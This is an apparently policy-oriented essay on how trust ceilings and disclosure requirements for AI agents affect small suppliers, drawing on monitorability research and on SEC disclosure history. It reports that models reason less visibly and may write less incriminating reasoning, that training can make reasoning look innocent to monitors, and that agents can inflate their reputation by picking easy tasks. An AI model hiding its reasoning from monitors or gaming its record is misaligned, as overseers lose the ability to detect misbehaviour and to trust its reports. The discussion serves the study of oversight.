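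A fraudster can pay itself at almost no cost, but to influence the shop it must also spend real money with suppliers the shop already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fraudulent supplier's rating can't exceed the amount spent this way. To reach first place on the lists of all 813 buyers in their test, an attacker would have to spend $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under a standard rule that only counts shared customers. But an attacker who targeted only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, could reach first place on its list for $291.

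Anduin predicted which new supplier a buyer would pay next about as well as the standard rule did. But a payment doesn't show that the supplier did good work, and the test covered only buyers who returned and tried a new supplier, fewer than 1% of the total. A buyer sees no rating for a new supplier until another buyer who has used one of the same suppliers pays the new one. The new supplier could get a rating sooner by spending money with the right suppliers, as an attacker would, but its rating would then depend partly on its budget. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers, who have no payments to start from, begin with lists of approved suppliers. If many do, suppliers already on those lists will have an advantage.

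*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of work and giving more weight to strictly checked results. In its example, one agent has succeeded in 92% of 500 debugging tasks, and a newer one has succeeded in 85% of 30 security audits checked by experts. The newer agent gets a security audit of software that handles $10 million, because success at debugging is weak evidence of skill at auditing. This helps specialist entrants, since an incumbent can't use a long record in one kind of work to win jobs in another. An agent with no record might have to post a larger stake, work in an isolated environment or complete demonstration tasks, which could include probes like Red Hat's. Chishti and colleagues don't settle the right mix of these requirements and haven't built the system.

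In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, agents that have earned little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, and both loosen as their reputation grows. The caps resemble the small starting limits that let a shop try out unknown refund agents. They suit a developer who can't afford a deposit, because the developer mainly gives up time and business rather than cash. But the relying party has to pay for the oversight, and may prefer an established agent that needs less of it. The paper also warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A shop can guard against this by choosing the tasks itself, including some difficult ones whose correct answers it already knows.

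## What openness costs a developer and who can pay for it

A new supplier that has no reputation and can't afford a deposit can still let the shop look inside its agent. So far, developers of well-known agents have disclosed fairly little. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent using public information and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and only three agents had documented testing by outsiders.

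Agents sold to businesses had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one. Business platforms mostly treat safety as data security and compliance. For example, a security firm tested HubSpot's agents for weaknesses, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

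Staufer and colleagues found that the largest AI companies reported most thoroughly on safety. But their index covers only agents that attract a lot of public interest or come from prominent or highly valued companies, so it doesn't show how much small suppliers disclose.

Small companies do better in an index of the companies that build the underlying models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their models. IBM scored 95, and the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. The next seven, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than those four, so wealth can't be the main reason for openness here. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years.

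The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter standards for several questions, which may explain part of the fall. It also scored four companies for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. If customers' questions can make companies more open, a trust ceiling might too.

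Identifying an agent is inexpensive, so cost also can't explain why so few developers do it. Only seven of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. A website that recognizes an agent can block it, so a platform that wants agents to identify themselves has to treat identified agents at least as well as disguised ones.

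### Opacity that developers can't simply switch off

A developer that publishes its existing test results still can't show reasoning that its model never wrote down. This problem is growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. The institute had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. By December, some properties had weakened faster than the institute anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

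In one test, the institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test solved only those that would take about six minutes. Google DeepMind also reports that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions.

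According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers an explanation. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Later stages of training can make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

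Developers may be able to restore some lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and monitoring improved in all three. A trust ceiling could give developers a reason to pay for such training. It could also make them more cautious about architectures that improve performance but produce less readable reasoning, a caution that Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had urged in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

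### Copying

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, its developer may not want others to see it. A competitor can train a model on its outputs, a practice called distillation, and written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI companies let customers see, OpenAI still provided only summaries in May 2026. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and returned nothing by default for its strongest models.

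In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the agencies' claim that one company, Moonshot AI, had drawn on 18 models. In February, according to Just Security, Anthropic had said that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CyberScoop adds that distillation is also common in legitimate research.

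But the agencies' list of copied models includes OpenAI's, so hiding the raw reasoning evidently didn't prevent copying. Hiding it probably does make each exchange less useful to the copier. A developer that gives one shop a log under contract takes a much smaller risk than one that shows its model's reasoning to every customer.

Copying does the most harm to companies whose models are worth copying. A small supplier that rents its model has few secrets of its own to reveal in the model's reasoning, but it can't show a shop what the model's owner withholds. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If a platform required visible reasoning for higher levels of trust, these three companies would decide how much trust many of their customers' agents could receive. Each also sells its own agents, and could show a platform reasoning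 that it withholds from competing suppliers.

### Customers' data

A refund log contains customers' names, addresses and purchases. The shop already has this information about its own customers, so a log of the agent's work for the shop reveals little new. A log of the agent's work for 50 other shops is much more sensitive, but it is also the best evidence of how the agent behaves.

An established supplier therefore has more evidence than a new one but can show each client a smaller share of it. It can remove names and addresses from the fields meant for them, but free text is harder to clean because an agent's reasoning may repeat anything a customer wrote.

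Logs also create a security risk, since each copy is another place a thief can steal the data from. Publishing the details of an agent's safeguards may also help attackers. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't justify withholding a summary of test results or refusing to show the shop its own log.

### The price of readable reasoning

A developer can sometimes make an agent's reasoning easier to monitor by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, using a family of models whose initial training differed in computing power by up to a factor of 100. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power to do the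 same work. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax". It is similar to Han's verifiability tax, but OpenAI has measured it.

OpenAI doesn't give one figure for the drawbacks of openness across all uses. It trained each model only once, measured ability in mathematics, science and coding, and didn't count the extra time users have to wait.

Suppose deciding a refund costs 2 cents with the larger model and 5 cents with the smaller one. The tax is the 3-cent difference, which is negligible for an agent that saves the shop $2 per refund but too high for one that saves a cent per letter sorted. The tax per refund is the same whether a supplier handles a thousand refunds or a million, so it doesn't favour large suppliers much.

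Somebody also has to read the reasoning, usually with another AI model. OpenAI monitors all use of tools by Astra's outside customers, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the computing cost as significant. A cheaper method is to ask the model follow-up questions only when something needs a closer look. In OpenAI's preliminary tests this improved monitoring, but mostly because of the reasoning the model wrote while answering rather than the answers themselves.

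Reasoning that anyone can read isn't necessarily more informative than hidden reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these experiments, OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor than the outside models. Yet OpenAI hid its models' raw reasoning from customers, while the outside models' reasoning was fully visible. The comparison left out tests that involved tools, so the result may not hold for agents. Still, a platform that gave credit for visible text alone could have ranked these models in the wrong order.

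### Fixed costs and who can pay them

Audits and specialist staff cost a small supplier much more per task than a large one. There is no standard audit for AI agents, so there is no standard price, but suppose an audit costs $50,000 a year. The table shows how this would affect a supplier that receives the full $2 each refund saves the shop.

| Refunds a year | Audit cost per refund | Left from the $2 |
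|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $10 | A loss of $8 |
| 25,000 | $2 | Nothing |
| 1 million | 5 cents | $1.95 |
| 10 million | Half a cent | Almost all of it |

If the supplier updates its agent four times a year and needs a new audit each time, it has to handle 100,000 refunds a year to cover the cost.

The largest companies can support much closer inspection than this. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A supplier with ten employees could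 hardly host six examiners, and METR couldn't send six to every supplier that wanted them.

Small suppliers can still benefit from these inspections if they rent the models the assessors examined. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can concentrate on a few models because so many agents rely on them. A supplier would also have to pay for an inspection of the instructions, tools and memory it adds, but that should cost less than inspecting the whole agent.

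A platform could also lower the cost by auditing at random. If it audited one supplier in ten each year and split the bill among all of them, each would pay $5,000 and would break even at 2,500 refunds instead of 25,000. The chance of being audited next would give the other nine a reason to behave well, but the platform would have no new evidence about their agents. Random audits are therefore better at deterring suppliers from knowingly cutting corners than at finding faults that nobody has noticed.

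Small suppliers can also be open by using open-weight models. A supplier can run such a model on its own servers, record all the reasoning the model writes, and let an auditor examine the model without asking its maker for permission. But the supplier may still be unable to answer questions about how the maker trained the model. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential makers of open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 out of 100 for transparency.

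### Which companies a limit on unreadable reasoning would affect first

A trust ceiling based on readable reasoning might initially hold back the leading AI companies more than their competitors. Suppose a platform reserves its highest permissions for models that must write out their reasoning to solve anything harder than a ten-minute problem. On UK AISI's measure, Astra would fail this test and the earlier models would pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that better text prediction consistently increases what models can do without written reasoning. If so, the companies with the best models would usually reach the limit first.

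This would help entrants that use older or smaller models, but not those that rent the newest ones. The advantage might not last, because the leading companies could offer their own smaller models for sensitive work and can better afford to develop other kinds of evidence.

The limit could also favour a worse-behaved model. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. A platform that followed this principle strictly would choose Sol and might suffer more failures as a result.

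The comparison of flags isn't conclusive, however, because OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. This uncertainty is a reason to care about readable reasoning even when an agent's measured conduct is better.

A platform could reduce the conflict by requiring readable reasoning only where it helps. UK AISI finds that monitoring still works well when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. OpenAI thinks the risk that Astra evades its monitors may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A strong model can probably decide on a $50 refund without writing anything down, so the shop learns more from the log and its own accounts than from the model's reasoning. Written reasoning is more useful when an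 agent spends hours negotiating a contract.

### When the record gets better but the agent doesn't

If a platform rewards clean-looking records, developers have a reason to improve the records instead of the agents. Suppose 10% of agents are careless, and reviewers who read agents' reasoning flag 80% of the careless agents and 5% of the careful ones. Only about 2.3% of the agents that pass are careless, so the review is very informative. If developers then train their agents to write reasoning that reviewers like, reviewers might flag only 10% of the careless agents and still flag 5% of the careful ones. About 9.5% of the agents that pass would then be careless, which is hardly better than the 10% expected from choosing at random.

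The records would look better than before, and the platform might conclude that its ceiling was working. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitors can miss bad behaviour if little besides the written reasoning would reveal it. Training that rewards agreeable explanations could have this effect even if developers don't intend to deceive anybody.

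OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by treating a model's reasoning as a private workspace and not penalizing the model for what it writes there. If every customer could read the raw reasoning, a developer would be under pressure to train out anything embarrassing, which would make the reasoning less useful to monitors. This is a better argument for hiding reasoning from the public than the fear that others will copy it.

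Logs of actions are harder to polish in this way if something outside the agent records them. To make such a log look better, the developer mostly has to make the agent act better. A platform could therefore base penalties on actions and use written reasoning mainly to decide which actions to investigate. It should also compare a random sample of records with independent evidence, such as the shop's refund accounts, because otherwise it may not notice that the records have stopped being informative.

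Companies can also polish their disclosures without revealing more. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, and concluded that the scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into its reporting. That effort is useful if it produces new information, but a platform that wants safer agents shouldn't give the same credit for a report that is only better written.

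### Confidential inspection

A developer that fears copying can let a trusted third party inspect its agent and tell relying parties only the conclusions. Suppose the developer has a secret worth $1 million, and each outsider who sees it has a 1% chance of leaking it. If the developer shows it to 100 shops, the chance of at least one leak is 63%, and the expected loss is about $634,000. If it shows only one auditor, the expected loss is $10,000. Even after a $50,000 audit fee, the developer's expected saving is more than half a million dollars. Using an auditor also keeps shops from seeing each other's customer records.

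A supplier with three clients gains nothing from having an auditor inspect its secret confidentially. Showing the secret directly to the clients carries an expected loss of about $30,000, while the auditor's fee and the risk of the auditor leaking it come to $60,000. With these figures, confidential inspection saves money only for suppliers with about seven or more clients. A platform that accepted only an auditor's certificate would therefore impose an unnecessary cost on the smallest suppliers, which could open their logs to their few clients instead.

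The shop also has to trust an inspector whose evidence it can't see. If the developer chooses and pays the inspector, the inspector has a reason to be lenient. Similarly, Los Angeles restaurant inspectors seem to have been lenient with kitchens just short of an A. The platform could instead choose the inspector and pay from a fund that all suppliers pay into. It would still need to know what the inspector was allowed to examine, which version of the agent the report covers, and whether the developer removed or delayed anything. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI address some of these points, but both companies can redact parts of the reports.

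Confidential inspection can overcome a developer's reluctance to share information, but it can't recover reasoning that a model never wrote down. An inspector would have to look for that reasoning in the model's internals, and the science of interpreting them is still immature. Until it improves, an inspector can vouch for an agent's logs, tests and safeguards with more confidence than for how the agent reached its decisions.

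## What disclosure rules did to companies and markets

US securities regulators have twice imposed something like a trust ceiling on small companies. Each time, a company that disclosed nothing could keep trading only in a worse market, even if it had a clean record. Roughly three quarters of the affected companies ended up there both times.

### Losing a place on the Bulletin Board

The OTC Bulletin Board was an electronic service that displayed share prices for companies too small for the main stock exchanges. Before 1999, its smallest companies didn't have to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Rose's *Balancing Public Market Benefits and Burdens for Smaller Companies Post Sarbanes-Oxley* reports that the SEC had noticed a surge in fraud on the board in the late 1990s. In January 1999 the SEC approved a rule that removed companies from the board unless they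 filed current financial reports with the SEC or with their banking or insurance regulator. The rule took full effect in June 2000. The SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) notes that companies that left could still have their shares quoted elsewhere, such as on the Pink Sheets, a service that required very little information.

Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the rule pushed more than 2,600 companies, about 76% of those that hadn't been filing, onto the Pink Sheets. Probably fewer than 1,000 complied. Molitor, in *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?*, gives the official count, which includes companies outside Bushee and Leuz's sample. The board's operator reviewed 5,601 companies and removed 3,187. Of those removed, 205 later met the requirements.

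The rule affected liquidity, meaning how easily investors can buy or sell a share without moving its price, as well as the prices themselves.

| Companies | Liquidity | Share price or market value |
|---|---|---|
| Already filing | Rose and stayed higher | Rose around news of the rule |
| Began filing to stay on the board | Rose | Fell around news of the rule |
| Moved to the Pink Sheets | Fell permanently | Fell by 6% to 25% |

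The companies in the middle row did what the regulators hoped for, and their shares became easier to trade. But investors apparently expected the reports to cost more than they were worth, which is plausible because the companies' average market value was only about $9 million.

The gain for companies that had always filed is more surprising, since the rule required nothing new of them. Bushee and Leuz suggest that these companies benefited from other companies' disclosures, and the board's reputation may also have improved. But this result depends on a comparison with small NASDAQ companies during the tech boom and bust of 1999 and 2000, when the two groups might have diverged anyway. If the effect is real, a supplier that already shares its agent's logs could gain from a trust ceiling without changing anything, in addition to any gain from some competitors losing permissions.

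Molitor complains that the rule only hid fraud, because most of the removed companies reappeared on the Pink Sheets. The number of securities quoted there grew from about 1,000 to about 4,000. Rose adds that the rule shut down "a kind of incubation chamber" for small companies. A platform that limits opaque agents may likewise send them to platforms with fewer checks, where a careless shop is more likely to trust them.

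Investors in the less regulated markets seem to be worse off. In *The Twilight Zone* (2013), Brüggemann, Kaul and colleagues examined more than 10,000 stocks traded outside the exchanges. In a 2017 summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that liquidity falls and crash risk rises from the Bulletin Board to the Pink Sheets, and again from there to the Grey Market, where disclosure requirements are weakest. Some of this difference must arise because weaker companies end up in less regulated markets. The researchers therefore also looked at companies that changed markets, and still found that trading conditions varied with the rules.

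In 2007 the operator of the Pink Sheets tried the milder approach of introducing tiers based on disclosure. *Private Intermediary Innovation and Market Liquidity* finds that liquidity changed afterwards. Share prices had moved in the same direction around a key date before the operator released the tiers, so some investors seem to have expected the tiers to matter. This is a reason to try labels on opaque agents before imposing a ceiling.

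### Losing a public price

The second rule went further than the first, because it left companies that didn't disclose information with no ordinary public market. The SEC's *Publication or Submission of Quotations Without Specified Information* (2020) amended Rule 15c2-11, which governs when brokers may publish prices for shares traded outside the exchanges. From 28 September 2021, brokers could publish these prices only if current information about the company was publicly available. Shares in other companies moved to an "Expert Market", where brokers could post only orders that customers had requested, and the public couldn't see those orders.

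Bartlett and Honigsberg (2025), in *When Disclosure Pays*, studied more than 3,000 securities whose issuers had no current disclosures when the SEC announced the rule. About 800 issuers began disclosing in time. Trading in the other issuers' securities dried up almost immediately. The average number of dealers offering to trade a security fell from nearly six to fewer than three, and the share of securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from roughly 90% to under 15%.

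Companies that began disclosing did much better, even those with no revenue. Dealers became more active in their shares, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Bartlett and Honigsberg report that share prices rose by an average of 19.5% more than the market over the three days around the first sign of compliance, and by 27.0% over six days. Their abstract gives the 19.5% figure for companies that disclosed a bigger loss than in their previous report.

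These gains don't show that the information was worth that much to investors. Suppose a share is worth $1.00 with a public price and 60 cents if the company loses that price for staying silent. While investors think the company is equally likely to disclose or stay silent, they will pay about 80 cents. When the company publishes its accounts, the share rises to $1.00, a gain of 25%, even if the accounts contain nothing new. Much of the gain comes from escaping the penalty, so a harsher penalty would have produced a larger gain. Similarly, a platform that saw suppliers' sales jump after they opened their logs could easily overestimate how useful the logs were.

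*Amended SEC Rule 15c2-11 Impact* (2021), published by OTC Markets Group, which runs this market, shows that most of the companies whose shares lost their public price were small. The median share price was two cents, and the median issuer was worth about $360,000. OTC Markets Group moved 2,247 securities to the Expert Market, but these had accounted for less than 5% of the dollar value of trading. Another 3,055 securities became eligible for public prices. Nearly all of these were foreign, their median issuer was worth $1.6 billion, and more than a third qualified through an exemption for large international companies.

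A platform could accurately report that a trust ceiling affected under 5% of all business, or that the same ceiling excluded most of the suppliers that had disclosed nothing. The share of business affected is a better measure of the immediate loss to customers, but the share of suppliers excluded is a better guide to future competition, because a supplier that is tiny today might have challenged an incumbent in five years. Many of the two-cent companies were probably not about to challenge anybody, so their disappearance from public view is weak evidence of what happens to promising entrants.

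Bartlett and Honigsberg also point out that a company's insiders decide whether it discloses, although the other shareholders bear much of the cost of silence. So the silence of most companies doesn't prove that disclosure was too expensive for them. Some insiders may have had something to hide, and the same may be true of some developers that accept a trust ceiling.

### Larger companies gained more

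An older rule, from 1964, had better results. Companies on the main US stock exchanges had been required to disclose detailed information since 1934, and Congress extended these requirements to companies traded elsewhere if they had enough assets and shareholders. The newly covered companies had to register with the SEC, publish audited accounts regularly, send shareholders detailed statements before votes, and report insiders' holdings and trades.

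Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, assembled prices and accounts for 1,196 of these companies. They compared companies that had to begin all four kinds of disclosure with similar exchange-listed companies, which the law didn't affect. Between January 1963, when lawmakers were beginning to debate the change, and November 1965, when it was clear who had complied, investors in the newly covered companies earned 11.5% to 22.1% more than expected. A company's shares rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that it had begun to comply.

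Two checks support the result. The unusual gains stopped after November 1965, when investors were learning almost nothing new about the law. The most affected companies also outperformed those that had already been filing some of the reports. But the longer-term gain over exchange-listed companies is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences in the kinds of companies in each group. Robert Battalio and colleagues questioned the effect in 2011, because most of the companies had already been sending certified accounts to their shareholders. If the law had made disclosure outside the New York Stock Exchange more valuable, moving to the exchange should have mattered less afterward. But they found no significant difference before and after the law in how share prices reacted when companies announced plans to join.

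The companies newly subject to all four requirements had an average market value of about $280 million in 2005 dollars, roughly 30 times the average on the Bulletin Board. A fixed cost that is minor for a $280 million company can exceed the benefit of disclosure for a $9 million one. This is a reason to expect trust ceilings to work better among established suppliers than among new ones, even if both have equally good agents.

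Greenstone and colleagues found that the newly covered companies' sales and income also grew faster than those of companies on the exchanges. They suggest that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, but they can't rule out that shareholders gained only what insiders lost.

The same kind of study couldn't show that an agent had become safer, though it is much better evidence of how suppliers might respond to a ceiling. Investors judge a company by what it earns for them, and a company can earn more by wasting less money or by mistreating customers who never find out. Investors can also spread their losses over many companies, while a shopper whose address an agent leaks never chose the agent and can't spread the loss. Share prices and trading conditions don't show how many wrong refunds a ceiling would prevent or how many records it would keep private. To learn that,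 somebody would have to count failures across a whole market, including those of agents that moved to another platform.

### Staying below a threshold

The obvious way to protect small suppliers is to exempt them. The United States tried this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 of the act required an outside auditor to examine the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. The SEC repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

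Peter Iliev used this threshold in 2010 to estimate what the requirement cost. Companies just above and just below $75 million are much alike, but only those above it had to comply. By this comparison, the rule raised audit fees by 86%, or about $530,000 for the average company in the sample. The estimate is based on the rule's first years and on companies near the threshold, and regulators later simplified the audits.

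*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, finds a smaller increase. In a sample of 96 companies from 2019 to 2023, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. The $219,000 is about 0.08% of the value of an average company in the 1964 study, but 2.4% for an average company on the Bulletin Board. The sample is too small to represent all US companies, and audit fees don't include the time that a company's own staff spend on the work.

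Exempting companies from audits can also hurt the people who rely on their accounts. GAO examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% reported weak internal procedures, compared with 59% of the 44 others. The exempt companies were also smaller, so the missing audits may not explain the whole difference.

Exemptions can also discourage companies from growing. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2007), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies below the $75 million threshold with somewhat larger ones, before and after the act. The companies below the threshold began to invest less, pay more cash to shareholders and reduce the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter, and the SEC's test measured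 their size at the end of that quarter. Companies close to the threshold used these tactics more often. The tactics seem to have worked, since the companies that used them were more likely to be below the threshold a year later.

Crossing the threshold was also hard to reverse. Until December 2005, a company that had crossed it could get out only by keeping both its revenue and its public float below $25 million for two years in a row. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) points out that because the threshold counted only shares, it gave companies a reason to borrow instead of issuing more shares.

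Gao and colleagues couldn't tell whether managers kept their companies small to save shareholders money or to avoid personal scrutiny. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later studied several thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012 and found that more companies sat just below each one than would be expected by chance, a pattern called "bunching". The further companies hold themselves back to stay below a threshold, the more they must expect compliance to cost. From this, Ewens and colleagues estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median US public company 4.1% of its market value. They also found that these costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of public companies.

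The height of a threshold can strongly affect whether suppliers grow. Suppose a platform requires every supplier whose agents handle more than 10,000 refunds a year to pay for a $50,000 annual audit, and suppliers earn $2 per refund. A supplier with exactly 10,000 refunds earns $20,000. With a few more, it loses about $30,000, and it needs 35,000 refunds to earn $20,000 again, so few suppliers would try to grow from 10,000 to 20,000.

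The platform could avoid this by charging each supplier 50 cents for every refund above 10,000 until the supplier had paid for the audit. A supplier would then keep at least $1.50 from each extra refund. The platform would have to cover the rest of the bill until the supplier reached 110,000 refunds, but it would see inside growing suppliers' agents much earlier than if they had stayed small to avoid the audit.

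### Size thresholds in AI laws

Three US states have size thresholds in their laws on frontier AI, the most advanced AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares all three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | When | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
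| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to the others, plus an annual independent audit |

California's law also sets a computing threshold, covering developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some duties, such as reporting incidents, apply to these developers even if their revenue is below $500 million.

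The revenue threshold is unlikely to make many developers stay small. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It then needs $25 million of extra annual revenue to make up for crossing the threshold, or 5% of the $500 million threshold. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would add that much annual revenue in less than a month. The incentive to stop growing is slight compared with the 10,000-refund threshold, where a supplier had to grow to three and a half times its size. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a large developer can't avoid the rules by splitting up.

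A developer can control its use of computing power more precisely than its revenue. It can plan a training run that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and may lose little by doing so. A threshold defined by computing power also covers fewer capable models as training becomes more efficient. If developers do bunch below a threshold in these laws, they would probably do so first at the one for computing power.

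The audits in Illinois could impose a larger fixed cost than the published frameworks, so their effect on competition may not be visible until after 2028. Even then, a study like Iliev's would be difficult, because it needs many similar companies on each side of the threshold and very few companies train frontier models.

Most suppliers of agents don't train such models. A small company that rents a model and builds a refund agent on it has no duty to publish a safety framework under these laws, but a shop that imposes its own trust ceiling will still want to see the agent's log. A large developer has to produce documents that it can also show to relying parties. The exemption can therefore save a small supplier money while leaving it with less evidence than its larger competitors have. A state could reduce this disadvantage by letting exempt companies use the same reporting system voluntarily,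 with a shorter form and free templates.

### Fewer companies that innovate

Forced disclosure can also change what companies do, because their competitors read the disclosures too. Economists call the resulting losses proprietary costs. A European study gives the most direct evidence that small companies bear more of these costs.

European countries require companies to publish their accounts but exempt smaller ones from some of the requirements, and the size limits differ between countries. An industry of mostly medium-sized companies may therefore have to disclose a lot in one country and much less in another. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) uses these limits to study how disclosure affects spending on new products and methods. According to VoxEU, an earlier version compared whole industries within countries, because a study of single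 companies would count what a company loses by publishing its accounts but could miss what its competitors gain from reading them.

Where the rules made companies publish their accounts, fewer companies innovated and the average company spent less on innovation, but total innovation spending in an industry didn't fall. Breuer and colleagues found that other companies, especially larger ones, benefited from the published information, and that innovation became concentrated in fewer, mostly larger companies.

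The average company can cut its spending even when the industry's total doesn't fall. Suppose an industry has 20 small companies that spend $2 million each on innovation and two large ones that spend $30 million each, for a total of $100 million. After a disclosure rule, each small company halves its spending to $1 million and each large one raises its spending to $40 million. The total is still $100 million, but the large companies' share has risen from 60% to 80%. The average percentage change, counting every company equally, is a cut of about 42%.

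Small companies seem to suffer more partly because their accounts reveal more. When a company that makes one specialized valve publishes its profit, everybody can see how profitable that valve is, whereas a conglomerate's published profit combines hundreds of products. According to Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies*, the discouraging effect was strongest for smaller companies in niche markets with few competitors. A larger competitor can learn from the accounts that the niche is worth entering, and the small company then has less reason to develop the next valve.

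Breuer and colleagues checked the result in Germany, where companies had long been legally required to publish accounts, but many didn't until the government began enforcing the rule more strictly in 2007. They found the same pattern, with less innovation, particularly among smaller companies. Measures based on patents also supported the main analysis. The researchers caution that the concentration could reflect features of the European setting, and spending figures can't be used to judge whether the inventions that disappeared would have been any good.

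This is the strongest evidence so far that openness can protect incumbents. Under a trust ceiling, a small supplier might not develop an unusually good refund agent if a large competitor could learn how it worked from the agent's log. Total spending on agents could stay the same, so a platform that looked only at the total would miss the change.

But European companies' accounts are public, and a supplier that shares its log confidentially should avoid much of this loss. The evidence is strongest against platforms that make suppliers publish their logs, or that sell competing agents and can read the logs they collect.

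### Surgeons and difficult patients

A disclosure rule can also change whom a provider is willing to serve. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because the best surgeons often take the hardest cases and might otherwise have looked like the worst.

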